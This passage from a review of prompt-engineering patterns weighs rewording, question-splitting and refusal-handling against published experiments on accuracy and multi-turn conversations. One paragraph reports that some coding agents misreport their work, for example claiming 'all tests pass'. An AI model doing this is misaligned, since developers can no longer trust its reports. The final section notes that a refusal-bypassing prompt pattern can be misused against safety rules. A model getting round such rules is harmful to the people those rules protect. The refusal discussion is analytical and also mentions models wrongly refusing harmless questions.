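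The gap is wider for code. A short test that logs in and inspects the cookie can show whether the login code sets the HttpOnly flag, while looking up the fact about HttpOnly cookies can't. Another test could try a wrong password and check that the server refuses it. If a test fails, the error message gives the model a specific problem to fix, like the faulty move in Blocksworld.

Tests cover only the cases somebody thought of, and a model that writes both the code and the tests may make the same wrong assumption in both. A fact list is more useful for claims that are awkward to test, such as how long a signed token stays valid by default or whether a licence allows commercial use, but someone still has to look those claims up.

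The source used for checking can also be unsuitable. When Polat and colleagues checked band gaps, a property of semiconductors, their program flagged 116 values as errors. In 107 of those cases, the model had correctly given the experimental value, while the database held a calculated one. A developer could make the same mistake by checking code against the documentation for a different version of the library. Automated code scanners also raise false alarms. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), on models that audit code for security flaws, applies the idea behind Chain-of-Verification by having the model check each of the scanner's warnings against the code.

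Coding agents can run tests and install packages without being asked, which makes a separate fact list less necessary. But the records of developers' sessions showed that some agents misreport what they did, so a claim like "all tests pass" in a summary still needs checking. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) proposes checking such claims against a record of the commands that actually ran. A developer can do a simple version of this by reading the test output instead of the agent's account of it.

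## Experiments on rewording a question before answering it

Question Refinement changes the question before the model answers it. It ranked first in the requirements experiment, but this is weak evidence about rewording because nobody in that experiment accepted or declined a new question. Experiments in which a model rewrote a question and researchers graded the answers provide better evidence.

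A rewrite may state the same question more clearly, or it may add details that the user never gave, such as session hijacking in the refined login question. A program can also try many versions of a prompt and keep the one that scores best on test questions, but a person with a single question rarely has a way to score the versions. *TAPR* (2026) warns that a rewriter trained on a measure such as exact match can produce prompts that score higher on that measure without being more useful.

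### Rephrase and Respond

Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ran the closest early test of rewording in *Rephrase and Respond*. They noticed that GPT-4 often misread questions that seem clear to people. When asked whether someone was born in an even month, it sometimes took "even" to refer to the number of days in the month.

The one-step method adds the instruction "Rephrase and expand the question, and respond" after the question. In the two-step method, a model first rewords the question in a separate prompt, with instructions to keep all the original information. The same model or a different one then receives both versions in a second prompt and uses the reworded question to answer the original. Unlike Question Refinement, neither method asks the user to approve the new question.

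GPT-4 answered ten sets of between 104 and 369 questions:

| Share of answers that were right | Plain prompt | One-step rephrasing |
|---|---|---|
| Was this person born on an even day? | 54% | 93% |
| In an even month? | 58% | 84% |
| In an even year? | 57% | 90% |
| Which of two people is older? | 98% | 100% |
| Common-sense multiple choice | 84% | 85% |
| Working out a date | 70% | 76% |
| Is this sentence about sport plausible? | 80% | 85% |
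| Join the last letters of two names | 52% | 99% |
| Join the last letters of four names | 21% | 87% |
| Is the coin still heads up? | 75% | 99% |
| Average | 65% | 90% |

Four other wordings of the instruction averaged between 87% and 89%, so the gain didn't depend on one lucky phrase.

Clearer questions can't explain all of the gain from rephrasing. A request to join the last letters of "Paul Liz" is hard to misread, yet GPT-4 answered "uliz". Rephrasing probably helps there because the model writes more before it gives an answer. In the coin examples, GPT-4 answered the plain question with a bare yes or no, while its "rephrased" replies often followed the coin through each flip. Deng and colleagues also print twelve replies to reworded questions about birth days. Eight of the nine that give the date first are right, while two of the three that start with yes or no are wrong. In one of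 those two, the question mentions the "day of the month", and GPT-4 still says that Barack Obama, born on August 4, was not born on an even day. The sample is tiny and hand-picked, but it suggests that a request to reason first would have produced part of the gain.

Deng and colleagues compare rephrasing directly with "Let's think step by step" on two further tasks, which they present as cases where that request fails to help. On a test about stereotypes, GPT-4 avoided the irrelevant option 84% of the time with either the plain prompt or the step-by-step request, and 98% of the time with rephrasing, so rephrasing seems to have an effect of its own. On the other task, supplying the missing first character of a Chinese idiom, GPT-4 got 37 of 105 right with rephrasing and 34 with the plain prompt, since rewording a question doesn't help much if the model doesn't know the idiom.

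Weaker models gained less from rewording. For 45 of the 220 sports questions, GPT-3.5 included a request to rephrase in its reworded question, and then replied with another question. The researchers deleted these requests before measuring accuracy, which an ordinary user would not have done. Even so, GPT-3.5 and Vicuna, a small open model, did slightly worse on the sports questions after rewording. Vicuna scored about 4 to 5 points higher on five tasks when GPT-4 reworded the questions than when Vicuna did.

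### Tests on code

Rewording seems like it could help a lot with programming tasks. *From Failing to Passing* (2026) cites research in which ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete task descriptions lowered the share of programs that worked on the first try by 20–40%. But if a description doesn't say how to sort a list, a model that rewords it can only guess and add that guess as a requirement.

*StoryCoder* (2026) had models retell programming problems as stories and then solve them. The results below are for problems from the contest site Codeforces, with each model using stories it wrote itself. A problem counts as solved if at least one of five programs worked.

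| Model | Original problem | Story only | Original and story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.2% | 58.9% | 53.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 34.6% | 42.3% | 35.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 44.6% | 32.5% | 48.7% |

Replacing the problem with a story raised two models' scores by about 7 points and lowered Haiku's by 12. Including both versions reduced the gains for the first two models but turned Haiku's loss into a gain of 4 points. On two other coding tests, using both versions also beat the original alone by 2 to 3 points, averaged over the three models. This gives developers a reason to keep the original question in the prompt beside the refined one. In the paper, paraphrasing alone did not fundamentally improve the models' reasoning, so the stories must have done more than change the wording.

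Extra instructions can also make answers worse. In *An Empirical Study on the Effects of System Prompts in Instruction-Tuned Models* (2026), the open model GPT-OSS-20B solved 21% of a set of Python problems with a basic standing instruction, 24% with a more structured one, and 17% with one that stressed unusual cases. The paper suggests that the last instruction distracted the model from the main task. The researchers designed these prompts themselves, but a refined login question that lists three kinds of attack could similarly distract a model from writing a developer's first working version.

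Rewording a question may help little when it is already in plain language. *Do not copy and paste! Rewriting strategies for code retrieval* (2026) tested rewriting queries in searches for existing code. On a benchmark made up mostly of ordinary-language queries, no rewriting strategy beat the original queries, whichever model did the rewriting.

### Details the user never gave

*Conversational User-AI Intervention* (2025) took ineffective prompts from real chatbot conversations and had models rewrite them. The rewritten prompts drew better responses while preserving what the user wanted, and they worked better later in a conversation, when the model had more context. They also often contained assumptions about the user's goals, which were plausible but could be wrong. For example, a rewrite might assume that a web application needs passwords when the company's staff all log in with security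 keys.

In *REPROMPT* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026), one model interviews another that plays the user, and the interview becomes a detailed programming plan. The real user has to confirm each stage. People who tried the resulting web applications rated their overall satisfaction at 6.3 out of 7 for games and 6.5 for tools. Satisfaction is a reasonable measure for a game, where an invented detail may be welcome, but a poor one for a login system, which can look fine and still accept an expired token. The models' instructions also include "simplify your requirements to make it more manageable for the LLM", so the models could drop a hard requirement before anyone writes code.

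An experiment with image generators shows that unwanted detail can make results worse. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (2024), Jahani, Manning and colleagues asked 1,893 people to try at least ten times to recreate a target picture. One group used DALL-E 2, another used its successor, DALL-E 3, and a third used DALL-E 3 with its default setting, in which GPT-4 first silently rewrote each prompt, typically by adding detail.

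Without prompt rewriting, DALL-E 3 beat DALL-E 2 by 0.0164 on a scale of similarity to the target image. With hidden rewriting by GPT-4, its advantage fell 58%, to 0.0069 (95% confidence interval for the reduction: 40% to 76%). Jahani and colleagues read the rewritten prompts and found that GPT-4 had often added irrelevant details or subtly changed the meaning. Such details generally improve a picture, but the participants wanted a particular one.

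People's own rewording worked much better than GPT-4's. When the researchers ran the DALL-E 2 group's prompts through DALL-E 3, they got about half of DALL-E 3's advantage over DALL-E 2. The other half came from DALL-E 3 users adapting their prompts after seeing what the model produced. Their prompts were 24% longer on average, so the problem with GPT-4's additions was their content, not their length.

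The 58% doesn't carry over to text, since the experiment covered only one kind of generator and one task. Jahani and colleagues leave programming and other text to future research. The mechanism probably applies to text too when the user has a specific result in mind. A developer whose code must meet a specification is much like someone copying a picture, and a rewrite meant to improve the request in general can make the code fit the specification less well. Hidden rewriting also interferes with trial and error, because a developer who changes one phrase and gets different code can't tell whether the phrase or the rewriter caused the difference. Question Refinement avoids this problem by showing the new question and letting the user decline it.

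### When the new question means something else

Changing one word can change what a sentence implies. In an example from *LGMT* (2026), "My car has four wheels" implies that the speaker owns a car, but "My vehicle has four wheels" does not, since the vehicle could be a quad bike. A reader who skims a refined question would easily miss a substitution like that.

Larger models don't necessarily avoid such changes. *When Less is More* (2026) had models compress passages and then reconstruct them. In one case, "The dwarves are funny, except maybe Thorin" came back as a claim that Thorin is funny and the dwarves are not. The larger models kept the gist fluently but were less sensitive to relations like this. In Deng and colleagues' examples, however, the strongest model made the fewest mistakes. Both results can be right, because rewording a short question is easier than compressing a passage.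 Rewording a long technical question with many conditions may be more like compressing a passage.

Telling the model to change as little as possible may not help much either. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), GPT-5 mini revised essays using feedback from human experts. Its revisions differed more from the originals than people's revisions of the same essays did, even when the prompt asked for minimal edits. The researchers compared numerical representations of the texts, which also reflect style, so some of the difference may be harmless. However, *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026) found that rewriting a claim in a more hedged style significantly changed a fact-checking model's confidence in it.

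Accuracy scores can miss cases where rewording changes a question's meaning. GPT-3.5 reworded a question about whether Abraham Lincoln was born in an even month to ask whether the month had an even number of days. Lincoln was born in February 1809, which was the second month and had 28 days, so the answer to both questions is yes. In an ordinary year, the two readings give the same answer for January to July and different answers for August to December, so a model that always misread the question could still be right more than half the time. Vicuna made a more damaging change when it reworded "Yesterday was April 30" as "today is April 30". A model that reasoned correctly from the new version would give tomorrow's date as May 1 instead of May 2.

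The same thing happens when a rewrite assumes something false about the world. Suppose the model rewrites the developer's question as "How do I configure FastAPI's built-in login page securely?" FastAPI has no built-in login page. A model that accepts the premise may invent settings for one, and each added detail makes the answer look more credible. A model that can still see the original question may notice that the developer never mentioned such a page. It is less likely to catch the error if the user pastes only the refined question into a new conversation.

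It is still unclear how often this happens with technical questions, so the earlier figure of 80% for refined questions that keep their meaning remains an assumption. Haiku's results on Codeforces, where its score fell from 44.6% to 32.5%, give a rough idea of how common it could be. If Haiku solved intact problems as often as before, the retelling must have removed something essential from about 27% of the problems it could normally solve. The true share is lower if the stories also made intact problems harder to follow, which they may have done.

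### Does wording still matter to the best models?

In *Humanity's First Exam*, published in November 2026, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google tested 18 models on 544 simple questions that models sometimes get wrong. The questions form 136 families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When they had to get a whole family right across repeated tries, they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

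Wording is only one possible reason for the drop. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that the variants change the wording, the objects or the layout. Some of them are therefore different questions with different answers. Occasional errors also add up. Four independent answers that are each right 97% of the time are all right only 89% of the time, even if wording has no effect on the model. Kelly and colleagues also kept only starting questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong in four tries, so models look less consistent on the exam than they would on a random set of easy questions.

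Most of the remaining errors have little to do with phrasing. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that 79 of the exam's 136 question families include pictures, and that mistakes in reading those pictures account for 73% of the wrong answers. Rewording "How many mugs have no steam?" won't help a model that can't detect the steam in the picture. Extra reasoning raised scores much more on text questions than on picture questions, which suggests that a current reasoning model can often interpret an awkward question without a separate rewrite.

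The exam shows that a correct answer to one version of a question doesn't guarantee a correct answer to the next. The top five models solved every family when allowed four tries, so they had the ability but used it inconsistently. Rewording could therefore move a model from a version it fails to one it gets right, or the other way round, and nobody knows in advance which. An easier use of rewording is to ask the same question twice, in different words and in separate conversations, and to look up the answer if the two responses differ. Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement, since a model can repeat the same mistake.

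The problem is much larger for weaker models. For the worst of the 18, the rate of success in at least one of four tries was 80 points higher than the rate of success in all four. *Measured or Real* (2026) put 2,365 easy science questions to 15 models in 32 prompt formats, which varied the wording, the order of the options and the number of worked examples. It measured how reliably a single format showed which questions a model found hard, on a scale where 1 means perfectly. No model scored above 0.65, and accurate models could still be unstable. A model may therefore get a question wrong in one format and right in another.

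The order of a prompt can matter as much as its words. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (Romanov and Niederer, 2025) reports a test in which a model correctly identified a protocol in all ten tries when the task came before the background material, and in none when the background came first. The test covered only one task and a handful of tries, but a developer can easily vary the order before asking a model to rewrite anything.

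### Refining the same prompt repeatedly

Deng and colleagues had GPT-4 reword a question about Lincoln's birthday three times, feeding each new version back in. By the third round, both published runs interpreted the question as asking about the "day of the month", although one had missed this in the first two rounds. The question also grew longer each time, and one run added a request for details about Lincoln's birth date that was not in the original. The examples show the interpretation becoming more consistent, but the researchers did not measure accuracy after each round.

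Refining a prompt against test results has produced modest gains. For *WybeCoder* (2026), a system that writes programs together with proofs that they work, researchers refined one long prompt in stages. With the first version, GPT-5 solved 53.4% of the test problems within four tries. The coding agent Claude Code then studied records of past attempts and added instructions, which raised the figure to 56.1%. It also added misconceptions about the programming tools, and the figure rose to 58.7% after people removed them. The percentages fit a test of 189 problems, which would mean GPT-5 solved five more after each revision, a difference small enough to be partly luck.

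Refinement helps less when a prompt already works well. Romanov and Niederer list a project on extracting data from pathology reports in which repeated refinement lowered the rate of major errors from 1.13% to 0.99%. This eliminated about one in eight major errors, or 14 per 10,000 cases.

Much larger gains can come from counting a task as solved when any one of several attempts succeeds. Mohammadi Esfahani, Kahani and Ajila (2026), in *Prompt Optimization for LLM Code Generation via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program to choose at each step whether to keep a prompt, change some of its words or have a model rewrite it. After each step, the code generator wrote a program and the system tested it, stopping once every test passed. With one generator, DeepSeek-Coder, the method solved 85.5% of 500 Python tasks. Because success at any step was enough, more steps could only raise the score.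 Even with an unchanged prompt, a generator that solves a task on 20% of independent tries would solve it at least once in ten tries 89% of the time.

The fair baseline is therefore the plain prompt with the same number of tries. Mohammadi Esfahani and colleagues included a version that chose ten steps per task at random, and the trained program beat it, so choosing the right change seems to matter. They also tested single rewrites, where extra tries can't inflate the result, and having a model rewrite the prompt gave the largest improvement in most cases. But they used the same tests to decide when to stop and to score the result, which is close to the practice Huang and colleagues criticised in self-correction research. A developer with a good set of tests can work this way, but someone asking how to design a login has no tests to guide the rewriting, so the third rewrite may be no better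 than the first.

Long exchanges can themselves make answers worse. Romanov and Niederer cite research in which models' performance fell from 90% when a request came in a single message to 65% when it was spread over several. After a few rounds of refinement, it may be better to start a new conversation with both the accepted question and the original wording. Further rounds are more likely to help if the user adds a missing fact, for example by answering a question from the model.

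## Experiments on breaking a question into further questions

Either the model or the user can answer the extra questions that a Cognitive Verifier prompt produces. Splitting a question may help the model reason, and a user can supply missing facts. But this takes several messages, and models tend to do worse when facts arrive bit by bit.

### Questions the model answers itself

The research that White and colleagues cite in support of the pattern is on least-to-most prompting, which Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*. Suppose the developer's application sends each user a six-digit login code and allows five guesses a minute from any one internet address. The developer wants to know how long an attacker with 200 addresses would need to try every code. Least-to-most prompting handles this in two stages:

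1. The model splits the question. The prompt contains worked examples of splitting, followed by the developer's question. The model might reply that it first needs the number of possible codes and the attacker's total number of guesses per minute.
2. The model answers the smaller questions in order. A program asks for the number of codes, and the model answers 1,000,000. The program adds that question and answer to the prompt and asks for the guessing rate, which is 5 × 200 = 1,000 a minute. The original question comes last, and the model divides one number by the other to get 1,000 minutes, or nearly 17 hours.

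In self-ask, which Press and colleagues proposed later in 2022, the model writes one follow-up question, answers it, and then writes another if needed, rather than listing all the smaller questions in advance. Press and colleagues studied cases where a model could supply each fact but failed to combine them, and found that self-ask made this failure less common. Because each follow-up is a short, separate question, a program can also send it to a search engine to get outside evidence.

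Zhou and colleagues used code-davinci-002, an earlier model related to ChatGPT, to compare least-to-most prompting with chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning without first splitting the question. The prompts for both methods included worked examples.

| Share of answers that were right | Examples without reasoning | Chain-of-thought | Least-to-most |
|---|---|---|---|
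| Join the last letters of 4 words | 0% | 84% | 94% |
| Join the last letters of 12 words | 0% | 32% | 74% |
| Turn long commands into actions | 17% | 16% | 99.7% |
| School maths problems | 17% | 61% | 62% |
| Number questions about a text (not football) | 59% | 75% | 82% |

The gains were largest where the splitting followed a simple rule. In the command task, a long command can be split into shorter ones, so "look thrice after jump" becomes one jump followed by three looks. School maths problems have no such rule, and the results there were mixed. Least-to-most prompting raised the score from 39% to 45% on problems with at least five steps, but did slightly worse than chain-of-thought prompting on two-step problems.

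People also supplied much of the skill in these experiments. For the commands, Zhou and colleagues wrote 8 examples of splitting and 14 of translation, choosing the 14 to cover everything a command could mean. A Cognitive Verifier prompt contains no examples. Zhou and colleagues warn that examples for one kind of problem often don't work for another, so a model shown how to split maths problems may not be able to split "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" They also found that once a person had split up the maths problems the model had failed, it could solve almost all of them. The hard part was therefore finding the right smaller questions, which Cognitive Verifier leaves to the model.

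Plan-and-Solve prompting, which tells the model to make a plan and then carry it out, is closer to what a user might type. Romanov and Niederer list an average accuracy of 76.7% for it on six sets of arithmetic problems, compared with 70.4% for a plain request to think step by step.

### How a wrong sub-answer spreads

If the model had output 100,000 as the number of possible six-digit codes, the final answer would have been 100 minutes instead of nearly 17 hours, even if every later step was correct. The developer might then spend a day strengthening a limit that was already adequate. Splitting the question makes this mistake easier to spot, because many developers would notice the wrong number of codes but few would see at a glance that 100 minutes was too short.

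The last-letter task shows how small errors build up. The model adds one letter at a time to the string it has so far, so a list of n words takes n − 1 joins. If each join succeeds with probability p, and no later step repairs a mistake, then

accuracy = p^(n − 1)

With p = 0.974, the formula predicts 92% accuracy for lists of 4 words, 83% for 8 and 75% for 12, close to the 94%, 83% and 74% that Zhou and colleagues measured. An error rate of less than 3% per step is enough to produce wrong answers for about a quarter of the 12-word lists.

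Most of these errors occurred when the model combined the parts. It rarely picked the wrong last letter, but it sometimes dropped or doubled a letter when adding it to the string. In one command, it correctly worked out that "run around right" means turning and running four times, but when it had to do this three times over, it wrote nine repetitions instead of twelve. Cognitive Verifier also ends with a combining step, so correct answers to all three of its questions don't guarantee a correct final answer.

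### What is left of the gain

Asking a model to reason in steps, known as chain-of-thought prompting, used to make a large difference. Romanov and Niederer list a test in which such a request, with no worked examples, raised accuracy on arithmetic problems from 17.7% to 78.7%. But *To CoT or not to CoT?*, which analysed more than 100 papers and tested 14 models on 20 datasets, found that the method helped mainly with maths and logic. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, it made almost no difference unless the question or the reply contained an equals sign. These results suggest that it might help with the guessing-time problem, but probably not with the question of which login method FastAPI supports.

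By the end of 2024, OpenAI was training its o1 models to reason at length before answering, and other developers followed. *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (2025), by researchers at the Wharton School, tested whether asking models to reason step by step still helped, using difficult questions repeated many times. For models without reasoning training, the request raised average accuracy a little but made the answers less consistent, and models sometimes failed questions that they otherwise got right. Reasoning models gained little or no accuracy and took longer to reply.

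OpenAI told users of its early reasoning models to avoid the phrase "think step by step", according to The Decoder's *Boomer prompts don't work with its new reasoning models, OpenAI says*. Anthropic says in *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* that it has since removed over 80% of the standing instructions in its coding agent, Claude Code, for models such as Claude Opus 5, with no measurable loss on its coding tests. Those instructions covered far more than reasoning, so this is only indirect evidence about Cognitive Verifier, but it suggests that a prompt written for a 2023 model may contain much that a current model doesn't need.

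More reasoning can lower accuracy. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tested models on tasks that involve the individual characters in a text. With four worked examples in the prompt, Qwen3.6-27B got 95.2% right with reasoning off and 88.6% with it on. According to the paper, long reasoning makes the format of the answer less consistent, so it does more harm than good when the model can already do the task. Reasoning can help when a model can't do the task in one step, as DeepSeek-R1's success in counting the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" shows.

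Users can now often directly adjust how much a model reasons. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chips for running language models, describes OpenAI's effort setting, which runs from "none" to "max". Higher settings use more tokens, so answers cost more and take longer. OpenAI advises developers using GPT-5.5 to raise the effort only if their own tests show a measurable improvement, because more effort can lead to "overthinking, unnecessary searching, or output quality regressions".

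Telling a current reasoning model to write and answer its own sub-questions therefore probably adds little accuracy. It may still be worth doing with a small model, or with reasoning switched off, when the problem has several dependent steps. It can also make the answer easier to check, as with the number of login codes, but asking the model to show its intermediate results could do the same.

### Questions the user answers

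In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) cut complete problems into pieces and gave them to models one message at a time. One problem asks "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?", which can't be answered without more information. Later messages add that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60, and that 2 melt every 15 minutes. Jay therefore gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. A model that assumed snowballs don't melt would answer three hours, an error it would avoid by asking about melting.

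Models often answer without waiting for facts like these. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (2025) scored models on whether they abstained while a question was still missing information, and most scored only about 0.2 to 0.4. Similarly, *SWE-chat* found that coding agents rarely stop to ask for clarification. Models do ask sometimes, and Laban and colleagues noticed in early trials that they often asked for the facts the user was holding back.

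Whether a model asks questions or makes assumptions also depends on its instructions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* tells developers to define a "collaboration style", which includes when the model should do each. A Cognitive Verifier prompt is a simple way to set this behavior, and reasoning training hasn't made it unnecessary.

These experiments can't show how many questions people are willing to answer, because a model played the user. Laban and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, which was given every missing fact. In the interview by Shi and colleagues, the simulated user keeps replying through questions about an application's components, main functions, extra features and page design. A real developer may lose patience or not know the answer. If, hypothetically, one user in ten gave up at each question, 73% would get through three questions but only 35% would get through ten. The model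 should therefore ask the most important question first.

### Why facts that arrive one at a time cost accuracy

Laban and colleagues took 600 instructions for six kinds of task, including writing Python functions and database queries, and ran more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models. Each model got the same instructions in three forms: whole, as a list of all the pieces in one message, and with at most one piece per message. Models scored 95% as well with the list as with the original instruction, which suggests that splitting it up lost little information. When the pieces came one at a time, scores fell by an average of 39% relative to the original instruction.

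The results for Python functions were:

| Share of functions that worked | Original instruction | All pieces in one message | One piece per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 96.6% | 88.7% | 72.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.4% | 95.7% | 68.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 78.0% | 76.2% | 65.6% |
| o3 (reasoning model) | 86.4% | 87.2% | 53.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning model) | 99.4% | 97.1% | 70.9% |

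Splitting an instruction into pieces could lower performance more than the experiment measured. A conversation ended as soon as the model gave a correct answer, so a model that received the pieces separately often had several tries, while a model that received the whole instruction had one.

The main problem was inconsistency. For each instruction, Laban and colleagues compared a model's good runs (the 90th percentile of its scores) with its bad ones (the 10th percentile). Giving the instruction in separate pieces made the good runs only 16% worse than giving it whole, but it more than doubled the gap between good and bad runs, to about 50 points. Setting the temperature to zero did little to reduce the gap.

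Laban and colleagues trace much of this to early answers. The model fills in missing details with assumptions, offers a complete solution, and then relies on that solution when the real details arrive. In the snowball problem, a model that has already answered "three hours" may adjust its old calculation badly instead of starting again. The two reasoning models did no better. Their replies were about a third longer than the other models', and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions. Translation didn't suffer in the same way, because a model can translate each new pair of sentences without changing the earlier ones.

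Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, tested this explanation by deleting the model's earlier replies from maths conversations and keeping only the user's messages, and accuracy partly recovered. They also had a language model review real conversations, and it judged that about 14% of GPT-5.2's replies had picked up something harmful from an earlier reply. In one coding conversation, the user asked for UMAP, a method of plotting complex data, and later wrote "use t-SNE instead", a different method. The model introduced a bug by carrying over a setting from the UMAP code, but wrote correct code when the earlier reply was removed.

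Huang, Choshen and colleagues retested 96 of the flagged problems after replacing the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, and all 96 disappeared. Some would probably have disappeared on any second try, but such a clear result suggests that the content of the earlier replies does more damage than the length of the conversation.

Experiments with newer models have also found losses. Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, applied the same method to factual questions, testing ten models and several search systems, again with GPT-4o-mini as the user. Answer quality fell by an average of 11.7%. In *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026), users added requirements to a program over eight messages, and 40% to 73% of the programs, depending on the model, lost something that had worked before. Later messages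 rarely restored it. Requests to handle errors and to accept a wider range of inputs did the most harm, and developers often think of these only after seeing a first version.

*Found in Conversation* (2026) trained models on maths problems that arrived in pieces, which recovered 75% to 100% of the lost accuracy. The problem may shrink as developers adopt such training.

### What this means for Cognitive Verifier

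The 39% loss is relative to a complete first prompt, which someone who needs Cognitive Verifier doesn't have. For a developer who forgot to mention the phone app, the relevant comparison is between the conversation and an answer to the incomplete question. GPT-4.1 wrote a working function in 73% of conversations where the details came out gradually. It would almost certainly have done worse with only the first message, which states the general aim without the details.

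The pattern also avoids part of the problem because its sample wording includes an instruction to wait until the user has answered all three questions. Laban and colleagues gave their models no such instruction, and expected that one would change the models' behaviour. A user can also answer all three questions in one message, so that the conversation has only two user messages. That may still be too many, since GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini became less reliable when an instruction was split over two messages. But in that experiment the models could offer a solution after the first message, whereas a model that only asks questions in its first reply has no early solution to rely on later.

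This protection disappears if the model gives a provisional answer along with its questions, as chatbots often do. It also weakens later in the conversation, once the user starts to correct the model's answer.

### Gathering the answers into one fresh prompt

Laban and colleagues tested whether repeating the facts repairs the loss. These are average scores for code, database queries, maths and commands to other software:

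| How the model received the facts | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All pieces in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per message | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per message, then all repeated at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |
| Each message repeats all earlier pieces | 61.8 | 65.3 |

Repeating all the facts at the end of the same conversation recovered about half of the loss. Putting the same facts into a single prompt with no earlier conversation avoided nearly all of it. The remaining difference of 14 to 18 points probably comes from the old replies in the conversation.

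Laban and colleagues therefore advise users to ask the model to consolidate everything they have told it, and to take the result to a new conversation. White and colleagues had suggested something similar in 2023, but their aim was to keep refined questions from becoming too narrow. They combined Cognitive Verifier with Question Refinement, so that the model asks four questions and uses the answers "to suggest a better version of my original question". Unlike a question refined without the user's help, this version contains new facts. In the login example, it might be: "My FastAPI service has only a phone app as its client. An outside company stores the passwords, and administrators must be able to log users out at once. How should I handle authentication?" If the developer pastes this into a new conversation, the model gets the developer's answers without the discussion that produced them.

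Whether the repair works depends on what goes into the new prompt. In the experiment, the list of facts was complete and correct because the researchers had taken it from a complete instruction. A model's summary of a real conversation may leave out a requirement, present one of the model's own assumptions as the user's, or bring back something the user has withdrawn. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) found that leading models sometimes treat withdrawn content as still in force. A developer who changed "browser" to "phone app" should check that the new prompt no longer mentions the browser.

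An accurate summary can work well. Huang, Choshen and colleagues took real conversations and replaced each of the model's replies with one sentence, and a model judged the resulting answers to be often at least as good as those based on the full text. In *Multi-Turn Reasoning When Context Arrives in Pieces*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models to keep a short running record of the facts, and these models did better than ones that relied on the whole conversation. But to have the model fix a function it wrote earlier, the user has to copy that function into the new prompt, since the facts alone won't reproduce it.

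Restating the facts was less dependable when the model also had to search for documents. Handa and Azad found that it nearly closed the gap with some search systems but not with others. Some searches failed even when all the clues arrived in one message, because the clues made poor search terms. One clue to a television series was that "it was created by whoever does the voice of Glenn Quagmire". A chatbot that searches the web is therefore likely to do better with a complete question that names the framework and the type of client than with a pasted list of answers such as "phone only" and "yes, at once".

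## Experiments on refusals and on answering anyway

A Refusal Breaker prompt tells the model to explain why whenever it declines to answer a question, and to offer wordings it could answer. Whether this leads to a more reliable answer depends on why the model declined.

### Four reasons for declining

The model may not know the answer, and rewording the question can't supply it. Suppose the developer asks which release of a little-used login library fixed a certain bug. The model could usefully suggest checking the library's change log, but it could also offer an easier question that it can answer, or reword the question and then guess.

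The question may be unclear to the model. "How do I make sessions sticky?" could mean keeping users logged in after they close the browser or sending each user's requests to the same server. Rewording works well here because the developer can easily pick the intended meaning.

The model may lack access to something, such as a file or a live database. Rewording the question helps only if it leads the user to supply what is missing.

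A model may also refuse because a rule forbids the answer, even if it could answer correctly. If it has misclassified a harmless question as dangerous, a clearer question may get a correct answer, but if the request is dangerous, refusal is the right response. White and colleagues warn that people can misuse Refusal Breaker to try to get round such rules.

Sometimes a question has no answer. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) lists the six such cases covered by AbstentionBench, a test of whether models decline when they should: a missing premise, an answer nobody knows, a false premise, a matter of opinion, an ambiguous request, and an answer that has changed since the model's training. When the premise is false, as with the built-in FastAPI login page in the earlier example, the best rewording removes the premise.

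*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) argues that one measure of uncertainty can't cover both a model's ignorance and unanswerable questions. A model can be confident even when a question has no answer, and it can be unsure when there is one. Researchers therefore usually test the two problems separately.

### Letting a model decline, then making it answer

The earlier arithmetic assumed that a model forced to answer would get 30% of its declined questions right. The real figure can be estimated from an experiment by Pan and colleagues. They tested 16 models on five datasets, including SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions with a single correct answer each. A model could decline questions on the first pass and had to answer those questions on the second.

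The Refusal Index is the rank correlation between how likely a model is to decline a question and how likely it is to get it wrong. A value of 1 means the model is always more likely to decline a harder question than an easier one, and 0 means its refusals are unrelated to difficulty.

A single run shows whether a model declined a question, but not how likely it was to do so. Pan and colleagues therefore sort the questions into four groups, according to whether the model declined at first and whether its eventual answer was right. They assume that each question has two hidden scores, one for the tendency to decline and one for difficulty, which follow bell curves with correlation ρ. They find the ρ that best fits the four counts and convert it:

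Refusal Index = (6/π) × arcsin(ρ/2)

They don't list how many second-pass answers were right, but working backwards through the formula from their published figures gives an estimate:

| Model on SimpleQA | Declined | Right, of those answered | Right, of those declined (estimate) | Refusal Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 58% | 20% | 0.52 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 50% | 32% | 11% | 0.42 |
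| GPT-4.1 | 6% | 36% | 16% | 0.28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 41% | 14% | 10% | 0.12 |

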